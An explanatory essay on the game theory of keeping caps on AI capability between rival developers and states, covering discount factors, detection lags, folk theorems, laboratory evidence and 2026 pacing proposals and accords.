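# Time horizons and discounting in keeping AI restraint agreements

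## What AI restraint agreements are and why keeping them depends on the future

An AI restraint agreement, or cap, is a deal in which rival AI developers or states limit how capable their systems become or how fast those systems improve. The limit could apply to the computing power used to train a model, the abilities a model may show in tests before its developer must stop, or how soon a developer may use a new model to help build the next one. A slowdown is a cap on speed, and a pause is a cap that allows no advance for a while. Promises about safety practice, such as hiring an auditor, are not caps, because a developer can keep them all and still advance as fast as it likes. A signatory breaches a cap when it advances beyond the limit while the other signatories still observe it.

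The likely signatories are the few companies that build the most capable models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and the governments that can regulate those companies, especially the United States and China. A cap would mostly give them time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if developers used it for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. That benefit would come later, while a signatory that breached the cap would soon gain a lead over everyone still waiting.

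No authority can compel a state that signs a restraint agreement to wait. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, and the United States and China can each veto enforcement measures in the UN Security Council. Companies inside one country answer to courts, but competition law often forbids rivals to agree on holding back their products, so a court might strike down such an agreement instead of enforcing it. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

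A legislature could remove that obstacle by writing the cap into law. The law would bind only companies in its jurisdiction, and the government could repeal it once it suspected a foreign rival of pulling ahead. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as US companies lead Chinese ones, because beyond that point Chinese projects that observe no limit would overtake them. So even a domestically enforced cap depends on what rival states do. An agreement between those states has no outside enforcer, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each signatory gains more by keeping it than by breaching it.

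### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each do better by betraying the other, and both end up worse off than if neither had. In the AI version each signatory chooses in every period, say every year, whether to comply with the cap or to race. It receives C when all comply, T (for temptation) when it alone breaches, and N when there is no agreement and all race. T is larger than C, and C is larger than N. Worst of all is to comply while the rival breaches. With made-up numbers, one signatory's payoffs look like this:

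| | Rival complies | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory complies | 3 (C) | 0 |
| Signatory races | 5 (T) | 1 (N) |

Racing yields 5 instead of 3 if the rival complies, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and receive 1, when both could have received 3 by complying. Signing an agreement does not change this outcome, because it does not alter the payoffs in the table.

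People who disagree about slowing AI often have different cells of this table in mind. Amodei holds that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may improve safety a great deal, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). In the model, this means that T is only a little above C, and C is far above N. Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, was among those who stressed the counterargument that slowing down lets adversaries with no such qualms catch up. That concern is about the zero in the top right corner. Both could be right. The ordering of the payoffs is also an assumption. A signatory that expected its own breach to end in catastrophe might rank C above T, and would then comply even if it placed no value on the future.

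The one-shot game omits the fact that AI developers and governments face the same choice repeatedly, and that each eventually finds out what the other did. A breach today can therefore end cooperation later. The simplest strategy that uses this threat is the grim trigger, in which a signatory complies until anyone breaches and then races forever. Against a rival who plays it, a signatory that keeps the cap receives C in every period, while one that breaches receives T until the rival responds and N from then on. The time between a breach and the other signatories' response is the detection lag, L. A longer lag makes a breach more attractive because the breaching party receives T for longer.

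According to the folk theorem, a general result about such repeated games, players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than it could guarantee itself however hard the others tried to hurt it. This requires that the players care enough about later rounds, can observe one another's moves, and never know that they have reached the last round. In the table, a signatory can guarantee itself 1 by racing, while mutual restraint gives it 3, so signatories can sustain mutual restraint under these conditions.

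The theorem shows only that mutual restraint can be stable. Racing forever is stable too, since no signatory gains by complying alone, so even patient signatories may race if each expects the others to. The condition about the last round also matters, because restraint fails if everyone knows which year the contest ends. In that year nobody has future cooperation to lose, so all race. That leaves nothing to protect in the year before, so they race then too, and the same holds for every earlier year back to the present. A drafter can read the theorem as a list of what an agreement needs, of which patience depends most on who signs.

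### Discounting and time horizons

The discount factor, δ, measures patience. It is the value today of one unit of payoff next period, and it lies between 0 and 1. If a period is a year and the rival plays the grim trigger, responding after one year, then with the payoffs in the table, a signatory that breaches gains 2 this year (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later year (1 instead of 3).

With a δ of 0.9, next year's loss counts as 1.8 today, the following year's as 1.62, and the endless series of losses adds up to 18. That far exceeds the gain of 2 from breaching, so a sensible signatory would comply. With a δ of 0.3, the same losses count as 0.6, 0.18 and about 0.05, and the whole series adds up to roughly 0.86, so the signatory does better by breaching. The cap, the rival and the punishment are the same in both cases. The critical discount factor is the lowest δ at which complying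 is at least as good as breaching. It lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and a short formula gives it from C, T and N.

A signatory discounts a future benefit because it is delayed and because it may never arrive. The hazard rate measures the second risk. It is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a signatory discounts next year's payoffs by 5% for the delay alone and sees a 20% chance each year that the agreement collapses for reasons it cannot control. A benefit one year away is then worth 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 times as much as the same benefit now. If the yearly chance of collapse is 70%, the figure falls to 0.285. A government or large company with ordinary patience could therefore have a yearly δ of about 0.3 if it had little faith that the agreement would survive, even though it would never treat a dollar next year as worth thirty cents because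 of the delay alone.

The effective discount rate, ρ, combines both parts into one number. It is the yearly rate at which a signatory marks down future benefits of the agreement, including for the chance that they never arrive. In the example with a 20% chance of collapse, ρ is about 25%. A signatory's time horizon is how far ahead payoffs still affect its decision, and it is short when ρ is high.

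Four pressures may shorten the time horizons of those who would sign an AI cap. Elections can do this to governments, investors can do it to companies, and changes of leader can do it to both. The fourth pressure, which can affect everyone, is the expectation of decisive AI, meaning AI so capable that whoever has it first could gain a lasting advantage or cause a disaster that ends the contest.

### What developers and governments had promised by December 2026

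These questions became practical in 2026. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research. The signatories said that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...", which is a prisoner's dilemma, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately set the pace of the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but neither asked for a slowdown nor promised one.

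Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September. He proposed three steps and said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee, so that they could verify its safety commitments and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. ABC News reports that Amodei considered a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible agreement with authoritarian governments. He thought testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself harder still. He compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties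 that capped missile numbers and left each side its deterrent.

Three of Amodei's main rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours, Berkowitz reports. Musk wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. These endorsements are weak evidence that any of the companies would keep a cap, because nobody had proposed a specific limit and public agreement with an essay is easy to abandon. The only firm commitment was to the first step, which Anthropic adopted on its own and Altman said OpenAI would adopt too. Sacks dared both companies to slow down without waiting for the government.

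The White House produced a document of its own on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding", as Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports. It contains four sets of practices, which Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, lists:

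- internal controls that track what models can do in sensitive areas such as biology and block them from launching cyberattacks
- a dedicated team to run those controls
- an external auditor to check that they work
- an independent board committee to oversee the team and review the auditor's reports

Several signatories already followed some of these practices. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" without specifying any. None of the four sets of practices limits how capable a model may become or how quickly, so the accord is not a restraint agreement as defined above.

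The accord at first had no timetable. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), also calls the accord "nonbinding".

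On 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an early outline for legislation. Its five principles are risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he calls this delay very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

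Those gaps also indicate how tempting a breach would be, because a developer that cheated for a few months could move from second place to first. The delay shows that one company will give something up for safety, but it shows little about whether a cap would hold, since no rival gave anything up in return and Anthropic can resume when it chooses. Earlier that month, a group said Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

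OpenAI answered the second essay within hours by proposing two safety principles for the whole industry, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese news report. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reports that the two companies now share data on how fast their models are improving but disagree about how to measure progress and when to slow down.

No binding limit on AI capabilities exists between the leading companies or between the United States and China. An executive order of 2 June directed US agencies to set up what the law firm Pillsbury describes as a voluntary framework for working with frontier developers. New York and California have laws on frontier models, but these cover safety plans and incident reporting and do not limit capabilities. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes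 in a footnote.

Most of the companies' promises concern inspection. Inspection could matter a good deal to a later cap, because inspectors can shorten the lag in detecting a breach, and Amodei regards embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on pace. The accord's auditors are currently less useful for that purpose because they report to a committee of the company's own board, and a rival deciding whether to keep its side of a cap might never see their reports.

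## Calculating how much patience a cap requires

We find the critical discount factor by comparing what a signatory's payoffs are worth today if it keeps the cap with what they are worth if it breaches. We again assume that a period is a year and that the rival plays the grim trigger. A signatory that keeps the cap receives C this year, C next year (worth δC today), C the year after (worth δ²C), and so on for ever. The series 1 + δ + δ² + … sums to 1/(1−δ), so the whole stream is worth C/(1−δ).

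A signatory that breaches receives T this year and N in every later year. Those later payoffs are worth δN/(1−δ) today. Keeping the cap therefore pays at least as much as breaching it when

C/(1−δ) ≥ T + δN/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives C ≥ T − δT + δN. Collecting the terms in δ gives δ(T−N) ≥ T−C, and so

δ ≥ (T−C)/(T−N)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor. With T = 5, C = 3 and N = 1, it is 2/4, or 0.5. A signatory that values next year's payoffs at least half as much as this year's will keep the cap. At exactly 0.5, the signatory is indifferent because both streams are worth 6.

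The denominator, T−N, is the sum of T−C, the yearly gain from a breach until the others respond, and C−N, the yearly loss afterwards. The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so nobody needs dollar values for C, T and N to calculate it. If the gain equals the loss, the threshold is 0.5. If the gain is a quarter of the loss, which is roughly how Amodei sees a modest slowdown, the threshold is 0.2. If the gain is three times the loss, it is 0.75.

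A signatory could also comply for now and plan to breach later. If the payoffs are the same every year, this possibility doesn't change the calculation, because next year's choice is identical to this year's. But AI developers' payoffs will probably change. T could rise sharply once models are close to automating research, and a cap that was safe in its first year might then fail in its third, so it makes sense to check the condition for the year when a breach would be most tempting.

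### How quickly the others must respond

The calculation so far assumes that the rival responds after exactly one year. Treating time as continuous allows for any detection lag L. A payoff t years away is worth e^(−ρt) times its value today, where e is about 2.718 and ρ is the effective discount rate. When ρ is small, it is close to the fraction of value lost per year, so a ρ of 0.1 means a loss of 9.5%. The gap between the two widens as ρ rises, and ρ can exceed 1. A ρ of 0.7 cuts a payoff's value by about half in a year, and a ρ of 1.4 leaves about a quarter of it.

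Keeping the cap for ever is worth C/ρ. A breach brings T for L years and N afterwards, which is worth T(1−e^(−ρL))/ρ + Ne^(−ρL)/ρ. Complying is at least as good when

e^(−ρL) ≥ (T−C)/(T−N)

This is the earlier condition with e^(−ρL) in place of δ. The "period" in the simple model is really the detection lag, and with L equal to one year the two conditions are identical. Taking logarithms gives the longest lag that a cap can tolerate:

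L ≤ ln((T−N)/(T−C)) / ρ

With T = 5, C = 3 and N = 1, the limit is ln 2/ρ, or about 0.69/ρ. The table gives this limit for three discount rates, and also for a weaker and a stronger temptation.

| Effective discount rate (ρ) | T = 3.5 (threshold 0.2) | T = 5 (threshold 0.5) | T = 9 (threshold 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 years | 6.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.7 | 28 months | 12 months | 5 months |
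| 1.4 | 14 months | 6 months | 2.5 months |

Only the product of ρ and L matters, so halving the lag offsets a doubling of the discount rate. This helps drafters, who can do little to make a government more patient but can often improve inspection. The lag includes more than detection, however, because it ends only when the response begins to harm the breaching party. If rivals need two months to notice a forbidden training run, three to agree that it is a breach and four to get their own programmes back to full speed, L is nine months. Under the middle column, a signatory with a ρ of 0.7 would still comply, but one with a ρ of 1.4 would not.

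Inspectors may also miss a breach entirely. If the other signatories would discover only a fraction p of breaches, the condition becomes p × e^(−ρL) ≥ (T−C)/(T−N). With a p of 0.8 and a ρ of 0.7, the tolerable lag in the middle column falls from 12 months to 8. If p is below 0.5, the cap fails no matter how patient the signatories are or how fast they respond, because a breach would probably never be punished.

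The formula also assumes that once the others respond, the breaching signatory is back to N, as if it had never had a lead. This assumption matters more for AI than for most agreements. If some of the lead lasts, the formula should replace N with what the breaching signatory receives after the response. If that is 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 2/3, and the tolerable lag at a ρ of 0.7 falls to 7 months. If it is 3, the same as under mutual restraint, breaching yields more than complying however short the lag is.

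### What the folk theorems prove

The formula is a special case of a theorem in the economist James Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). The theorem applies to games whose one-shot version has a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by departing alone. If some other outcome gives every player more than this equilibrium does, and the players discount the future little enough, they can sustain the better outcome when they repeat the game forever. They do this by threatening to return to the one-shot equilibrium for good after any departure. In the cap game, the one-shot equilibrium is for everyone to race, so Friedman's threat is the grim trigger. The threat is credible in the limited sense that once everyone is racing, nobody gains by stopping alone.

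Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that two players can sustain any outcome that gives each more than its minimax payoff, if δ is above some level less than 1. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest the other can hold it to when it responds as well as it can, so the result includes outcomes that are worse for some players than the one-shot equilibrium. In their construction, after a departure, both players use their minimax strategies against each other for a set number of periods and then return to the original path. Any departure during the punishment restarts it.

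For three or more players, the result needs another condition, which Fudenberg and Maskin call full dimensionality. Roughly, the players' payoffs must be able to vary independently, so that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment without also rewarding its target. Fudenberg and Maskin's counterexample has three players who always receive identical payoffs. Each player's minimax payoff is 0, yet no equilibrium gives them less than 1/4 on average, however patient they are.

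This extension matters little for caps. A signatory that races already holds its rival to the minimax payoff, N, so permanent racing is the harshest punishment available within the game. With the payoffs used here, no other strategy could sustain unbroken mutual restraint at a δ below 0.5. To lower this threshold, signatories have to change the payoffs, for instance by adding a sanction that makes N worse for whoever breached.

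Both theorems show that a cap can be sustained if δ is high enough, but finding how high δ must be for a particular cap takes a calculation like the one above. Racing for ever remains an equilibrium at every δ, so a high δ does not guarantee restraint.

The change at the threshold can also be abrupt. In a prisoner's dilemma example from Fudenberg and Maskin, the only equilibrium when δ is below 1/2 is for both players to defect in every period, but permanent cooperation becomes possible at exactly 1/2. If a signatory's true δ is near the threshold, an error of a few hundredths in estimating it could therefore change the prediction from a stable cap to an immediate race.

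The least realistic part of the grim trigger is that the punishment never ends. Racing hurts the signatories who impose it as well as the one that breached, so after a year or two all of them would gain by restoring the cap. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), Farrell and Maskin showed that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation players can sustain, because a player who expects forgiveness has less to fear from breaching.

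In the example, a breach gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each year of racing, so the discounted years of racing must add up to at least one full year. If racing lasts two years and the cap then resumes, δ + δ² must be at least 1, so δ must be at least about 0.62. The minimum falls to 0.54 for three years of racing and 0.51 for five. A single year is never enough to deter a signatory that discounts at all. Most of the deterrent therefore comes from the first few years, and a threat to race for five years deters nearly as well as a threat to race forever.

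### Signatories that differ in patience

Each signatory must meet the condition with its own δ. Suppose one signatory has a δ of 0.7, the other has 0.4, and both face the payoffs in the example. The impatient one breaches because its δ is below the 0.5 threshold. The patient one can foresee this and would receive 0 for complying alone, so it races too. When payoffs are equal and fixed, whether the cap holds depends on the least patient signatory.

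Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, analysed the extreme case, in which one side has no interest in the future. In a prisoner's dilemma where both sides choose at the same moment, that side cheats in every round, so the patient side does too. Cooperation can survive if the impatient side has to choose first and the patient side sees that choice before making its own, because the punishment then arrives at once. This is the limiting case of the detection-lag rule, since e^(−ρL) equals 1 for any ρ when L is zero.

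Signatories can also solve the problem by dividing the benefits unequally. Under the basic condition, a signatory complies if it receives at least T − δ(T−N) a year, which is 5 − 4δ here. The signatory with a δ of 0.4 needs 3.4, and the one with 0.7 needs 2.2. Together they need 5.6 and mutual restraint yields 6, so both will comply if the patient signatory pays the impatient one between 0.4 and 0.8 a year. The payment should follow each year's inspection, since otherwise the impatient signatory could take it and breach anyway.

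The same arithmetic shows that a suitable payment exists whenever the average of the two discount factors is at least 0.5. Obara and Zincenko (2017) found a similar rule for price-fixing in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*. In their model, firms compete on price and discount the future at different rates, and collusion is possible if and only if their average discount factor exceeds a threshold. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, derived a collusive path in which the less patient firms start with the largest market share and gradually cede it to the more patient ones.

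People seem to find this kind of bargain without much help. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) had players with different discount factors play repeated coordination games, where the difficulty is settling on one of several acceptable outcomes. The more impatient players received higher payoffs first, and even small differences in patience made coordination failures significantly rarer.

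Signatories to a cap may have difficulty finding something to transfer to one another. A cartel can shift customers between members, but much of what a cap provides is a lower risk of disaster, which no signatory can transfer. Signatories might instead offer money, chips or a looser limit in the early years. If they can offer nothing of that kind, the main concern is the least patient signatory.

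### Extra weight on the present

A constant δ implies that a signatory discounts next year relative to this year by the same factor as year six relative to year five. Many people instead put extra weight on immediate payoffs, which economists call present bias. The usual model multiplies every future payoff by an additional factor β, so payoffs now, next year and the year after have weights of 1, βδ and βδ². A β of 1 means no bias.

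Putting these weights into the comparison between complying and breaching gives

δ ≥ (T−C) / ((T−C) + β(C−N))

In the example this simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1+β). The threshold rises from 0.5 without bias to 0.59 with a β of 0.7, and to 0.67 with a β of 0.5.

Present bias raises the required patience more when punishments are short. With a β of 0.7, a two-year punishment requires a δ of 0.80, up from 0.62 without present bias. This fits the results in *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma*, a theoretical and simulation study in which present bias made forgiving strategies harder to sustain but had no significant effect on the grim trigger. One such strategy is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. A drafter who expects present-biased signatories therefore has a reason to avoid quick reinstatement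 after a breach, although signatories are also most likely to renegotiate long punishments.

Present bias also makes sincere promises unreliable. A signatory with a δ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5 has a threshold of 0.67 when it decides about this year, so it breaches. If someone asks whether it would keep a cap that begins next year, both the gain from breaching and the later losses lie in the future. β then reduces them equally, so the threshold returns to 0.5 and the signatory honestly answers yes. When next year arrives, it breaches. This is another reason to give little weight to the rival chief executives' endorsements of Amodei's essay. A decision that a signatory makes now and cannot later undo avoids this problem.

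It is uncertain how far this applies to organisations. Nearly all measurements of present bias come from individuals choosing between sums of money, and a board or cabinet may be more or less consistent than its members.

### What players do in experiments

Economists test these predictions by paying people to play the prisoner's dilemma for an unknown number of rounds. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability that everyone knows, and this probability serves as δ. It reflects only the chance of another round, because players usually collect all their money at the end of the session and so have no delay to discount.

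*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) contains the largest collection of such results. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers, with 2,415 players, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. In most of these experiments, each player played many separate games against changing partners, so they could see how behaviour changed with practice.

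Players cooperate more when another round is more likely, and this effect grows with experience. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 would increase cooperation in the opening round by about 13 percentage points in a player's first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, which reports one of the pooled experiments, found four times as much cooperation in games with a continuation probability of 0.75 as in single-round games.

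However, a discount factor above the critical threshold does not reliably produce cooperation. By the seventh game, players cooperated in the opening round 14% of the time when δ was below the threshold and 49% of the time when it was above, even though mutual cooperation was then an equilibrium. Results above the threshold also varied enormously between experiments. The effect of being below it is more consistent. In an earlier experiment, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation below the threshold sank to low levels as players gained experience. They concluded that meeting the threshold is necessary for experienced players to cooperate.

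The critical discount factor is too lenient because it assumes that the other side is certain to start by complying. A real signatory may doubt this, and will then care about its payoff from complying while the rival races (S), which the basic formula omits. Game theorists account for S with a test called risk dominance. Complying passes the test if it is still the better choice for a signatory that thinks the rival is equally likely to play the grim trigger or to race from the start.

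If the rival plays the grim trigger, complying is worth C/(1−δ) and racing is worth T + δN/(1−δ), as before. If the rival always races, complying brings S for one period and N afterwards, worth S + δN/(1−δ), and racing is worth N/(1−δ). Giving each case a weight of one half and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T−C+N−S)/(T−S)

With T = 5, C = 3, N = 1 and S = 0, the minimum δ is 0.6. A signatory with a δ of 0.55 would keep the cap if it were sure its rival would too, but would race if it thought the rival had only an even chance of doing so. The longest tolerable detection lag also falls, from 0.69/ρ to 0.51/ρ, or from about 12 months to 9 when ρ is 0.7.

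The stricter threshold also takes into account Sacks's objection about being overtaken. If being overtaken is much worse than the example assumes, so that S is −3 instead of 0, the critical discount factor stays at 0.5 but the risk-dominance threshold rises to 0.75. People who argue about whether a cap is realistic may therefore agree about everyone's patience and the value of mutual restraint, and disagree only about how bad it would be to be overtaken.

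Dal Bó and Fréchette's pooled data show how often players cooperated in the opening round on either side of each threshold:

| Game | Below critical δ | Above critical δ | Below risk-dominance threshold | Above risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | 51% | 36% | 54% |
| Seventh | 14% | 49% | 16% | 56% |
| Fifteenth | 17% | 53% | 20% | 63% |

In games between the two thresholds, experienced players cooperated about as rarely as in one-shot games. An extreme case from one experiment shows why S matters. δ was 0.75, above the critical discount factor of 0.5, but hardly anyone cooperated. Compared with mutual defection, a player who cooperated alone lost eight times what each player gained when both cooperated, which raised the risk-dominance threshold to 0.9.

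Even 0.6 is only a rough guide for the example, since some games above the stricter threshold also produced little cooperation. Cooperation rates were high only where the payoffs and δ were very favourable. Dal Bó and Fréchette measure how favourable they are by how confident a player must be that the other will cooperate before cooperating becomes worthwhile. For the cap in the example, a signatory with a δ of 0.6 must believe the other is at least 50% likely to cooperate. With a δ of 0.76 the figure is 19%, and with 0.9 it is 6%. Someone judging a proposed cap could calculate this figure and ask whether each signatory trusts the others that much.

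The players were mostly students, playing for small sums with perfect information about each other's moves, so the percentages do not transfer to governments. The first row may be the most relevant, because the differences between games grow as players practise, and the United States and China would not get fifteen attempts at an AI cap. In their first game, players cooperated about a third of the time below the thresholds and about half the time above them, so an inexperienced signatory's behaviour is harder to predict from δ than the later rows suggest. However, governments bring experience from other agreements, and players in the pooled data were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their previous partner had begun by cooperating.

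Those experiments vary the chance that the game continues. *The Effects of Time Preferences on Cooperation* (Kim, 2023) instead varies the delay between payments, and *Essays on Experimental and Behavioral Economics* (Kim, 2017) describes the design most fully. In the experiment, 226 Brown University students each played 20 games with a continuation probability of 0.75. They made all their decisions in one session but were paid for successive rounds at intervals of a week in one group and a month in the other two. One of the monthly groups also waited a month for its first payment, which removes present bias because no payment is immediate.

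In the last game, 84% of the weekly group cooperated in the opening round, compared with 68% of the monthly group and 90% of the group whose first payment came late. Both differences from the monthly group are statistically significant. Weekly payment also resembles a shorter detection lag, because punishment affects the player's bank account sooner.

The thresholds alone would not predict this result. With Kim's payoffs, the critical discount factor is 0.33 and the risk-dominance threshold is 0.5. The students' measured discount factors, multiplied by the continuation probability, come to about 0.68 for a week and 0.65 for a month, so both groups were well above both thresholds. More patience apparently still helps once cooperation is possible, though a gap of 16 percentage points is surprisingly large for such a small difference in measured patience. In the first game, the monthly group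 had cooperated slightly more than the weekly group. In Kim's online experiment, where people played one round a week, the more present-biased players cooperated less, but measured discount factors made no difference. The evidence that present bias harms cooperation is therefore more consistent than the evidence about ordinary patience.

### An experiment framed as an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that replaced the abstract game with a race between two technology companies. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 were included in the main regressions. In each round, each member of a pair chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and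 then continued with a probability of 0.8 after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, a large prize compared with the round payoffs of 0.6 to 2.4.

A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the group, and a winner who had chosen it less often faced a proportionally smaller risk. Participants chose Unsafe about 58% of the time overall, with rates of 64% in the lowest-risk group and 56% in each of the other two. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, contrary to Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered prediction.

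The opponent's previous move was a better predictor. In one regression, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe more than doubled after the opponent had chosen it. This resembles the conditional behaviour that trigger strategies rely on, and suggests how a single breach could spread. But the result comes from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han chose after seeing the data, and they caution against reading it as cause and effect. In the regression they had planned beforehand, the same association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

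The experiment cannot show whether patience makes restraint more likely, because every pair faced the same stopping rule and therefore the same horizon. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which language models played the same game, used the same rule and has the same limitation.

The critical discount factor also does not apply to the round payoffs. Each company received 1 when both chose Safe and 2 when both chose Unsafe, so N was larger than C. With T at 2.4, the formula gives (2.4−1)/(2.4−2) = 3.5, which is higher than any possible δ. Participants had no shared benefit from restraint to protect in each round. Their reason to choose Safe was that they could lose their own winnings by choosing Unsafe, and this risk fell only on the company that took it.

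## Allowing for a disaster that would hit every signatory

A disaster caused by advanced AI, unlike the losses in the race experiment, could end the payoffs of every signatory, including those that had kept the cap. That risk can make a cap easier or harder to keep, depending on whether the cap would remove it.

Suppose T, C and N are 5, 3 and 1 as before, and every year in which anyone races brings a 20% chance of a disaster after which all signatories receive nothing. A signatory that breaches gets 5 this year and 1 in each later year if no disaster has happened, which is worth 5 + 0.8δ/(1−0.8δ) today. Keeping the cap is still worth 3/(1−δ). The two are equal when δ is about 0.46, compared with 0.5 without the disaster, so the signatory needs slightly less patience to keep the cap.

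Now suppose the 20% risk exists whether or not the signatories race, perhaps because a developer outside the agreement creates it. All future payoffs then shrink by the same proportion, so 0.8δ must be at least 0.5, and the critical discount factor rises to 0.625. A risk that the cap leaves in place therefore raises ρ. A risk that the cap removes lowers N instead, so including it in ρ as well would count it twice.

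The fall from 0.5 to 0.46 is small because, once everyone is racing, the disaster can destroy only a payoff of 1 a year. The effect can be much larger when profits from AI are growing fast, since a disaster then destroys larger future profits.

### Pacing and racing with a moving safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse that case, starting from Amodei's call for pacing. Two firms each choose how fast to advance their capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety, which could stand for alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no risk while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, and its hazard rate stays the same or rises as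 the gap widens.

A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, two firms that advance together both earn more. The discount rate r covers every reason to discount except this disaster, which enters the model separately.

The main comparison is between pacing, where both firms advance along the safety line at speed g, and racing, where both go at full speed. If they pace, profits grow at g(α−β) with no risk. If they race, profits grow at α−β, but the firms face a hazard rate, λ, which for now is constant above the line. In multiples of current profit, the two are worth

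pacing: 1/(r − g(α−β))

racing: 1/(r − (α−β) + λ)

Pacing is worth at least as much as not pacing when λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β). The right-hand side is the extra growth that both firms give up by pacing, and λ is the risk they avoid.

A second cutoff applies to a firm that is ahead and considers slowing down alone. It gives up growth of (1−g)α, which is more than in the first case because the rival keeps advancing and keeps eating into its profits. Slowing alone therefore pays only if λ exceeds (1−g)α. The two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three regions:

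| Hazard above the safety line | What firms can sustain from a level start on the line | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1−g)(α−β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1−g)α | Pacing; racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium | Above 1 |

These results assume that the firms respond only to current capabilities and safety, not to past actions. When the hazard rises with distance above the line, the relevant figure is the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the line worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

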